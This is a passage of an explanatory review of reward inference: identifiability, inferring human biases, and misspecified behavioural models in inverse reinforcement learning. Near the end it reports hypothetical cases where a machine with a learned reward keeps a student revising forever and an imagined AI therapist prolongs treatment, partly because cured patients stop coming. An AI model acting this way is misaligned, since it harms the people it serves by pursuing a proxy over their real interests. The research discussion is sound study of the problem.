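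Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains in a single environment if the person follows the maximum-causal-entropy model. Suppose a kitchen has 10 states with 3 possible actions in each. The reward function then has 30 numbers. The policy reveals only 20 independent ones, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can choose any long-run value v for each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed policy π:

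reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

λ is the weight on the bonus for randomness. The formula means the observer can't tell how much of an action's appeal comes from the action itself and how much from where it leads. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. With one fixed environment, the observer can identify the reward only up to shaping and up to changes to the reward in situations that never arise.

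Economists face the same problem when they use dynamic discrete choice models to infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list identification among the foundational challenges that dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning share. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the standard economic model and the maximum-entropy model make identical predictions. Economists attribute a person's inconsistency to private shocks, such as a passing mood, while computer scientists attribute it to a bonus for randomness, and no record of behaviour could show which explanation is right. Economists usually deal with the identification problem by assuming the reward for one action in every state, for example that doing nothing is always worth zero. This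 supplies the one missing number per state. But the assumption can be wrong, since doing nothing is worse when milk is boiling over than when a person is in bed, and the data can't correct it.

### What more environments can settle

Changing the environment removes much of the remaining doubt. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, a simulated agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also like square y a little and go through y when that adds no steps. One new arrangement of walls reveals that y is rewarding. Another shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

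Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to estimate how much an agent values each state. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between staying in one state and moving to another. Then, in each other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The state's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the probability of reaching the best state that makes the agent indifferent, and each experiment halves the range in which that probability can lie. One environment can test every state at once, so 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01 would take about 27 environments.

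Amin and Singh call this much control unrealistic. They also tested a version in which the experimenter could only move the walls of a simulated maze. After one maze, the best method still misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5, when the best square was worth 10. Choosing further mazes by how much they would reveal was effective for recovering the reward. The gambles would be a more serious problem with people, because the proof assumes an agent that values a gamble at exactly its expected reward, and many people don't. In the Allais paradox, which involves a pair of choices between lotteries, a common pattern of answers is inconsistent with maximising expected reward, whatever values the prizes are given.

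Later results require less control. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing behaviour driven by the same reward under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments. For example, an observer could compare a patient and an impatient coffee drinker with the same tastes. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition for whether a particular set of demonstrators is enough. The demonstrators must share one reward function, which is more plausible for two people making coffee than for two people choosing a career.

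The environments also have to differ in the right way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. Learning in one grid yields a reward that works in both, while even unlimited feedback in the second can leave the learner with a reward that fails in the first. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the original assistance game still had the identifiability problem because it took place in a single environment, even though the person could try to teach the machine.

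All these repairs rely on the designer limiting what the reward can depend on. Amin and Singh let it depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues on the state and the action. If it can also depend on where the action leads, the shaping formula changes the reward without changing the best behaviour in any environment with the same discount rate, so no new kitchen would reveal whether the coffee drinker enjoys grinding. As noted above, a robot that learned the wrong one of these rewards would still act correctly in those environments.

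Weak will causes a more harmful ambiguity. Behavioural scientists find that people discount hyperbolically, so a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and slowly after that. Someone who discounts this way can sincerely plan at midnight to get up at seven, then press snooze at seven. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that for such people IRL generally can't infer enough to identify the correct optimal policy. Even a perfect record of their mornings might therefore not be enough to work out which course of action would be best for them.

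### When the observer must also infer the mistakes

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the person turns a reward into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens if the observer has to infer that as well. They describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p, their word for a behavioural model. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns the reward into the observed policy π. They assume that the observer knows all of π and how the environment works.

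Their first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return π whatever reward it receives. So the walker may want above all to swim to work, if their planner makes them walk past the bakery whatever they want. Observing the person in more environments can't rule this out, because π already covers what they would do in all of them.

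Regret measures how much value a machine could lose through this ignorance. It is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the machine follows, both measured by the person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy the machine follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward.

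A small example shows why. Suppose that, under the reward with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, the best scores 10 and the worst scores 0. A machine whose policy scores 7 has a regret of 3. If the true reward is instead the negative of that one, the worst policy becomes the best, still scoring 0, and the machine's policy scores −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 whatever policy the machine follows, so at least one is 5 or more. The bound describes the worst case over every possible reward, including absurd ones. A designer with good reason to think that only a few rewards are plausible could do far better.

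Armstrong and Mindermann read their theorem as an instance of the is-ought problem, David Hume's observation that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. In their version, behaviour is the fact and the reward is what ought to be. A Bayesian observer runs into the same difficulty when calculating how probable the behaviour is under a given reward, because the calculation needs a prior over planners:

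P(π | R) = sum over planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The comparison with Hume is inexact in one respect, because what a person wants is arguably just another fact about them, though one that observers can't see. But deciding which of their acts were mistakes involves a standard for how they should have acted, and observing their behaviour doesn't provide that standard.

### Three perfect and useless explanations

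Some of the pairs that fit are plainly absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three that work for any policy. Applied to someone who presses snooze at seven and gets up at half past, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person | What a machine would do for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Cares about nothing, presses snooze by reflex | Anything at all |
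| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly this routine | Preserve the routine |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do and always chooses the worst | Stop them doing any of it |

Each pair predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. In the indifferent and greedy accounts, the person never makes a mistake, while in the anti-greedy account, everything they do is a mistake. None of the accounts describes the ordinary case of someone who thinks they should get up but stays in bed.

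Scientists usually get rid of explanations like these by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A reward function that lists everything a person would ever do sounds hopelessly complicated, but it turns out to be close to the simplest available, for the following reasons:

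1. Any pair that fits can produce the policy, by applying its planner to its reward. A pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy.
2. Each absurd pair consists of the policy and a short instruction, such as "give 1 for whatever this policy does". It therefore can't be much more complicated than the policy.

If the shortest program for the policy takes a million bits and each of these steps adds 100 bits, then every pair that fits takes at least 999,900 bits, and the absurd pairs take at most 1,000,100.

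A second result is that the sensible explanation has a counterpart that attributes the opposite desires to the person, predicts the same behaviour, and is almost as simple. For any planner p, define a planner −p that does with each reward what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and turning one program into the other takes only two minus signs. For example, someone who wants to be on time but has a weakness for snoozing could also be described as someone who wants to be late but has a perverse planner that usually gets them to work on time.

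Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated. That would exclude all three absurd pairs but allow mixtures of them, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

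### What is proved and what is conjectured

The existence of a planner for every reward and the regret bound are both theorems. The results on simplicity are theorems too, but only for certain programming languages, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their conclusion is false in some languages. For example, one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is written "0" and every other pair takes pages. They therefore limit the results to "c-reasonable" languages, in which the operations they use, such as reversing a sign or picking the action with the highest reward, add at most c bits. They leave how small c should be to intuition.

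The size of c matters because a simplicity prior normally halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so a pair that is 20 bits longer than a rival starts out about a million times less likely. An absurd pair that is close to the simplest therefore gets more weight than the sensible pair only if the sensible pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is but do not prove it.

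They support this claim with three arguments. First, a sensible pair has to contain exact information about bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some people changed their minds about the Allais paradox after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

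These arguments make a good case that the sensible pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If the brain really does pursue goals through a flawed planner, those goals and that planner may be the shortest description of someone's behaviour. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would contain this description and an extra instruction. The best reply to this objection is the disagreements between cultures, which suggest that two observers could know everything a person would do and still differ about which acts were mistakes. This makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it.

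The result about negative rewards is more secure, because it doesn't need the conjecture and the difference in length is likely to be tiny in any ordinary language. Which version is shorter may depend on convention. Control engineers often write their problems as minimising a cost, and in a language built for them, the extra minus signs would be needed to describe a person who maximises a reward.

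Similar tricks can produce useless theories in physics, such as a law that only lists events. Physicists can show that such a law is useless by testing a situation that isn't on the list. No experiment can rule out a bad pair of planner and reward this way, because every pair that fits already predicts correctly what the person would do in any situation.

Referees for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, made some of these criticisms of the submitted version (NeurIPS, 2018). One wrote that the regret bound was already in the work of Everitt and colleagues, that the assumption about complexity needed justification, and that the constant could be large. The same referee expected the central claim to hold and raised their score after reading the authors' reply. Another complained that a paper with such strong claims about human behaviour included no experiments on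 humans.

A working IRL program is unlikely to infer that its user hates everything they do, because its designer has already chosen a planner, usually Boltzmann rationality. The theorems apply to the more ambitious goal of learning the planner and the reward together from behaviour alone. They are compatible with the weak form of the assumption, which relies on a correct behavioural model, but they show that the observer can't learn that model from the actions alone.

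### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". They conclude that designers need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's rewards or planners that observation cannot provide. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give some examples in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. People find this so obvious that a programmer might build it in without noticing, when correcting what looks like an error in the data. Others include the assumptions that moral values matter more than tastes and that unconscious prejudices are not part of what a person really wants.

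Gorman and Armstrong argue that a machine can't learn values from raw behaviour but could learn them from behaviour plus some labelled examples, where the labels are normative assumptions. They think the full list of assumptions would be too complex to write by hand, and expect programmers to add to it by trial and error. They also worry that the machine could become powerful before the list is finished.

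Assumptions can also come from how the person's brain reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards, and he has been betting as if he has them. Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, because his confidence has convinced her that he holds the winning hand. The two motives have exactly opposite rewards but lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This check works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean, and a human brain has no labels.

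People can read one another's aims, and they often agree about them. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues observe that people can infer a goal even from actions that fail, and so can help someone who is about to go wrong. The theorems apply to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. This is encouraging for a designer, because it means workable assumptions exist and people already use them. But agreement shows only that the assumptions are shared. Two friends who agree that a third secretly wants to leave her job might both be wrong, and observers from another culture might explain her behaviour differently.

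### Unlimited data and a model of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion by a less formal route. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, including what the person would say if asked what they wanted. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even for simple decisions in a toy world.

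Christiano argues that the difficulty comes from judging models by their accuracy, which is the usual standard. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine do what the person would do, mistakes included. To do better, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and two equally accurate models can differ on which parts those are. For this reason he calls the error model "the main affair". He doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than completely describing how they behave. If someone did find a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which most people would not want a machine to maximise for them.

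This argument rests on the lack of any known solution, so a good theory of human error could overturn it. Christiano also accepts that inferring goals works for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is nearly right. He doesn't expect it to work for designing a city or running a company.

One proposed theory of human error is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, a blunder in chess comes from searching too few moves ahead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that this assumption, unlike a preference for simplicity, may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It would exclude the anti-greedy planner, since seeking out the worst option is not a good use of time. But a greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person does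 needs very little thought, so the observer would also have to restrict the possible rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered resource rationality, but they thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes the premise that human values are irreducibly complex. People value many things because they lead to other things they value, so a machine that knows some of a person's values can infer others. For example, a person who wants their children to grow up healthy presumably doesn't want a catastrophe that would kill them, and a machine could infer this without ever seeing a catastrophe. This could greatly reduce how much a machine has to learn from behaviour. But the machine still has to get the first values right, and it has to assume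 that people mostly choose means that suit their ends. Behaviour alone can't rule out the perverse planner, which violates that assumption.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the is-ought argument to every method that learns from data about people. Someone who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding, or may be trying to influence what the machine does later. One answer is to assume a framework and use the data only to fill in the details. Assistance games do this by assuming that the person has a utility function, which plays the role of a reward. *The Specification Trap* argues that this assumption is itself a moral commitment, and a false one, citing the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that basic human values conflict and have no common scale. The assumption is a commitment, but Armstrong and Mindermann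 had already shown that any method needs one, so the objection has to be that this particular assumption is a bad one. Even a false assumption can be useful if small errors about people lead to only small errors about what they want.

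## Proofs and simulations on using a wrong model of the person

Suppose a person can have 10 now or 15 in three steps, and takes the 10. Their discount rate is 0.8, so the later prize is worth only 15 × 0.8³ = 7.68 to them today. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.99 concludes that the later prize must be worth less than 10 ÷ 0.99³ = 10.31 to them when it arrives. The observer's other assumptions are correct, including that the person made the best choice.

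| Assumed discount rate | Most the later prize could be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 19.53 |
| 0.81 | 18.82 |
| 0.90 | 13.72 |
| 0.99 | 10.31 |

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 or 0.99 rules out the true value of 15. This mistake does harm when circumstances change. If the wait fell to one step, the person would choose to wait, because 15 × 0.8 = 12, which is more than 10. A machine that had inferred a value of 9 for the later prize would take the 10 on their behalf.

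A small error looks harmless here, since assuming 0.81 instead of 0.80 lowers the limit by less than 4%. If that were always true, designers could start with a rough model of people and improve it over time. Theorists have proved some results that support this and others that count against it.

### What makes a model robust

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate define when a behavioural model is robust to being wrong. Let f be the model the observer assumes and g the way the person really chooses, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R′ that would explain it, meaning that f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to the difference between f and g if every such R′ is equivalent to R. The definition also requires that using f would give the right answer if f were correct, and that f can produce any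 policy that g can.

They use two standards of equivalence. Under the looser one, R′ and R must have the same best policies. Under the stricter one, R′ and R must rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must match |
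|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any pattern of mistakes, if the best action is always the most common and no action has zero probability | A wrong noise parameter β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus for randomness |

Boltzmann rationality does surprisingly well by the looser standard. Suppose a coffee drinker prefers fresh coffee to instant and instant to going back to bed, but chooses fresh coffee on 70% of mornings, bed on 20% and instant on 10%. No value of β produces those frequencies from those preferences, but an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that fresh coffee is best. The observer also wrongly infers that bed is better than instant, so when there is no fresh coffee, a machine relying on this inference will choose bed over instant for its owner.

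The condition that a person must choose the best action more often than any other allows for slips, but not for weakness of will, such as when someone presses snooze on most mornings while thinking they should get up.

The causal-entropy model can also violate the condition, because it describes a person who allows for their own future mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster unless they miss a connection. A traveller who knows they are careless may usually take the direct train, even though a traveller who never made mistakes would take the faster route.

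### Small errors with large consequences

The results in the table assume that the observer knows the person's discount rate and how the environment works. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that, for almost any natural model, a mistake about either one removes the guarantee of finding the best policies. They thought that if the assumed discount rate was nearly right, the inferred reward would presumably still lead to similar behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that similar behaviour is not guaranteed even then.

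To do this, they measure how far apart two rewards are. They first remove differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies, such as shaping, then scale both rewards to the same size and take half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that regret is a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They prove that if the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one, no model that ignores shaping can guarantee a distance below 0.5. This applies to all three standard models, in any environment where actions make a difference.

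The coffee drinker shows how this can happen. Their discount rate is 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. Under the observer's model, adding 910 to the reward for grinding beans and subtracting 1,000 from whatever the person does next changes nothing, because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. The data therefore can't rule this reward out. But at the person's real rate, the two changes add 910 − 900 = 10 to the value of grinding beans, whereas fresh coffee was only 1.8 better than instant. A machine that planned with this reward at the correct rate would grind beans for someone who clearly preferred instant. With the signs reversed, it would never grind any. If the observer's error were only 0.001, adding and subtracting ten times as much would have the same effect.

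A mistake about probabilities causes similar problems. Suppose a walker takes a shortcut that they think is dry half the time. Their behaviour depends only on the average reward, so a dry walk could be worth 2 and a wet one 0, or a dry walk 102 and a wet one −100, since both average 1. If the path is really dry only 40% of the time, the averages become 0.8 and −19.2, so the shortcut is worth taking under the first reward but not under the second.

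The same paper has a third negative result, for people whose choices differ very slightly from what the model predicts. With β = 1, someone who prefers fresh coffee by 0.02 chooses it 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers instant by 0.02 chooses fresh 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point is enough to mistake one person for the other. Skalse and Abate accept that this example is not very worrying, since a person with such a tiny reward hardly cares which coffee they get. But we can't tell β apart from the scale of the rewards by observing behaviour, so someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly would produce the same percentages.

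These theorems describe the worst case, as Skalse and Abate point out, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Nobody values grinding beans at 910 and the next step at −1,000, and an algorithm that prefers small rewards would be unlikely to infer those values. Restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For example, if the designer knows that only one event is rewarding, the discount rate has no effect on which policy is best. But the designer has to be sure that the person's real reward is among those allowed, which is easier when the person is parking a car than when they are pursuing a career.

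Skalse and Abate bring their results together in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that it would be very difficult to guarantee accurate inferences about real people. They recommend checking inferred rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other data, and having machines allow for errors in the reward. The coffee drinker who forgot the beans in the cupboard is a mild case of a machine being wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues, which found that this kind of mistake can be catastrophic.

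A behavioural model with hyperbolic discounting would be more realistic, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. Skalse and Abate proved that such a model generally leaves too much ambiguity to work out the best policy for the person.

### When the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they begin with a negative result of their own. They measure the error in a behavioural model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real policy. This divergence is the average, over the person's choices, of log(p/q), where p is the probability that the person takes the chosen action and q is the probability the model gives it. It is zero when the model is exact.

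Their negative result applies to any task with a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. Suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the observer sees them choose 0.9 and infers that they like high settings. Now suppose that people who like very low settings are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a tiny band around 0.9. If this band is a trillionth of the dial wide, they choose a setting in it only about once in a thousand tries, so the model describes them almost perfectly. But the observed 0.9 is then overwhelming evidence that the person likes low settings.

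Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the observed action. They prove that under an extra condition, the expected error is limited:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The number c measures how sharply the person's behaviour responds to their reward. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person switch to the alternative. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, improving the chocolate shouldn't make them choose vanilla.

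For example, suppose a coffee drinker values fresh coffee 1.8 more than instant. The observer assumes β = 1, which would mean the drinker chooses fresh 86% of the time, but the drinker is slightly more careless and chooses it 80% of the time. The observer therefore infers a difference of 1.39, for a squared error of 0.17. The divergence between the actual and modelled choices is about 0.0126. If the observer knows that the difference is at most 2 in either direction, c is at least 0.08 and the squared error can't exceed about 0.31. Halving the divergence would halve this limit, so a more accurate model of the person would reduce the worst-case error.

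Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence that a wrong discount rate can cause:

divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in rates / ((1 − assumed rate) × (1 − true rate))

For the choice between 10 now and 15 later, with rates of 0.99 and 0.8, the formula gives 5,700. Even for 0.81 and 0.8 it gives about 16, more than a thousand times the divergence in the coffee example. The formula proves that the error shrinks as the assumed rate becomes more accurate, but it is far too loose for a designer to use in judging when the rate is accurate enough.

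Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues set up the problem. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and they measure the distance between rewards by comparing the numbers directly. By that measure, a faint liking for coffee and a faint dislike of it are close together, although they lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity opaque and say that Hong and colleagues mostly leave it unexamined. Hong and colleagues do give a simple navigation task that violates it, and they warn that using the bound when the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that nobody notices.

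The two sets of theorems are compatible because the assumption of a single best-fitting reward rules out the offsetting 910 and 1,000 that caused the problem in the kitchen example. That assumption is fair when the unknown is one number, such as where a pilot wants to land, but much harder to defend when the unknown is everything a person values.

### Simulated people with known rewards

Since the negative theorems concern the worst case, they leave open how large the errors usually are. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this with simulated people. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation for someone who plans perfectly:

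V(now) = the highest, over all actions, of the average of [reward + γ × V(next)]

Changing one part of the equation at a time produces simulated people with different biases. A smaller γ makes them short-sighted. Inflating the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic, and replacing the highest value with a noisy choice makes them Boltzmann-rational. Chan and colleagues put these people in 20 random worlds, each with 10 situations and 64 possible rewards, and recorded up to 30 steps of behaviour. The observer used Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each reward from that behaviour.

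When the observer knew the bias, it often learned more about the preferences of biased people than of rational ones. Every type of bias except one modelled on prospect theory, in which losses can weigh more than gains, had at least one setting at which the observer learned more than from a perfect planner. A perfectly rational coffee drinker who prefers fresh coffee always picks it, whether they prefer it by 0.1 or by 100. A Boltzmann-rational drinker sometimes makes the other choice, and an observer who knows β can infer the size of the preference from how often that happens.

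Chan and colleagues found the same thing in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge between two others. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four possible rewards, so the observer gave the true reward a typical probability of 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead and cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, which raised the probability to about 50%.

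The benefit depends on using the right model. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality and the person had some other bias, the inference was sometimes worse than the observer's initial guess. In one simulated grid, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because they couldn't see as far as the larger one. The observer concluded that the small reward was nearly as good as the large one, or better.

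But in many cases the model only needed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. Treating a person who looked only a few steps ahead as one with a low discount rate, or the other way round, also worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. This seems to conflict with the proof that any error in the discount rate can be disastrous, probably because each simulated reward consisted of only three numbers with four possible values each, which left little room for large offsetting terms. The result is somewhat reassuring, but only for problems where designers can describe the possible rewards that tightly.

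Hong and colleagues also ran simulations, each with only one unknown number. In grids where a person had to avoid lava on the way to a goal, the unknown was the value of the goal. In a computer game about landing a spacecraft, it was the position of the landing pad. The simulated people were short-sighted, misjudged how their actions would turn out, or hadn't finished learning the game. In each case the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person.

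Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 real people playing the landing game. Many players failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were expert pilots would infer the wrong location for the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and mixed its predictions into the observer's model in growing proportions. The error shrank as the model came to resemble the players more closely. This is evidence that real mistakes needn't ruin the inference, but the researchers already knew where the pad was, and no one has comparable knowledge of what a person wants from life.

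One way to get a better model is to learn the person's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), by training a neural network to plan as a simulated person does across many similar tasks. They either gave the network the true rewards for some of the tasks or started it off close to a rational planner. Without an assumption of this kind, their method would face the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved unsolvable from behaviour alone.

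Learning the biases could improve on assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the harm from this outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Chan and colleagues describe the benefit as very limited for this reason. The inaccuracy is partly a limitation of 2019 networks, and better ones could reduce it, but the method would still need tasks with known rewards.

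### Treating means as ends

In a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans pointed out that people often do something unpleasant for a long time to reach a distant goal. For example, a student might study every night for a test. An observer with a short record of the student's behaviour sees the studying but not the test. Even with a longer record, an observer who underestimates how far ahead the student plans will conclude that the student enjoys studying.

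Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, proved how badly this can turn out. They distinguish the reward of a situation, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which also includes what it leads to. Their example has three situations, which can be pictured as weeks in a student's life. An ordinary week has a reward of 0, a week of revision −1, and the week of passing an exam a large positive number, say 20. In an ordinary week the student has a 1 in 15 chance of getting onto a course and starting to revise. They can then revise for as long as they like or take the exam, and after passing they go back to ordinary weeks.

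The student's best plan is to revise for one week and take the exam whenever they can, which earns an average reward of about 1.1 a week. Suppose a machine learns a reward that is 80% true reward and 20% value. The values below show how much better the student's prospects are than in an ordinary week.

| Situation | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 0 | 0 | 0 |
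| Revision | −1 | 16.8 | 2.6 |
| Passing the exam | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

The learned reward gives the student's own plan an average of 1.3 a week, because passing an exam means a long wait for the next course. It gives revising forever 2.6 a week, so the machine keeps the student revising and never lets them sit the exam. The student's true reward is then −1 every week, the lowest any plan can give.

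In this case the machine goes wrong once value makes up about 13% of the learned reward. If passing were worth 1,000 and courses came up one week in 1,000, about 0.2% would be enough. The theorem is that for any fixed share of value, however small, the machine will choose the worst plan if the final reward is large enough and the opportunities rare enough.

Unlike the credit in shaping, the learned reward for revision is never taken back, so a machine can collect it again every week.

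Marklund and colleagues also show how a machine could learn such a reward. In a common method, people compare two short recordings of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they judge only the rewards within each recording. If they also consider where each recording ends, and the recordings are one step long, the algorithm learns the value of each situation and treats it as the reward. That proof applies to learning from comparisons. Plain IRL is partly protected from this error because its models assume that people plan ahead, so they can explain grinding beans by the coffee that follows. The protection fails if the model has the wrong discount rate. For example, an observer who thought the coffee drinker cared only about the present would have to conclude that the drinker enjoys grinding.

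The theorem covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to later work. They expect the problem wherever the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and a step on the way is easy to repeat. Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018 climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists first ask a patient to hold off washing for a minute, then build up to longer periods. An AI that had learned to value the one-minute exercise for its own sake might repeat it forever, particularly since a cured patient would stop coming.

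### What simulated people cannot show

Chan and colleagues say they used simulations because they couldn't choose a real person's biases or find out that person's true reward. People have a mixture of biases, and psychologists haven't discovered them all. The researchers could have asked people what their true reward was, but the answers might be biased too, and correcting them would require a model of those biases.

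A simulation avoids both problems by leaving out much of what makes people hard to interpret. Each of Chan and colleagues' simulated people had one bias of a known type, which stayed the same throughout. A real person might be short-sighted about breakfast, patient about a pension and overconfident about both, and these biases might change within a day. The simulations found that knowing the type of bias is often enough, but this is encouraging only if real biases fit types that researchers have already described.

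Simulations also can't test whether a person's reward matches their considered judgement, because a simulated person has no judgement apart from the reward. When a simulated short-sighted person presses snooze, this counts as a mistake because the programmer chose a reward under which getting up is better. A real person might judge at midnight that getting up is better and disagree at seven, and no programmer has specified which judgement reflects the true reward.

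## Driving experiments comparing split-second actions with considered judgements

A driver may have two seconds to avoid someone in the road. An observer who infers the driver's values from the swerve assumes that those values had time to influence it. Researchers have tested this assumption in driving simulators and virtual reality, where they can stage fatal crashes without hurting anyone.

Most of the experiments adapt the trolley problem, a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill only one. In the driving studies, the utilitarian choice is the option that harms the fewest people. Most people favour this choice in surveys, so researchers often assume that drivers would make it if they had time to think. But some people sincerely reject it, so a driver who hits five people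 instead of one may not have acted against their own judgement, and researchers have to ask the driver to find out.

### Sixteen drivers and a school bus

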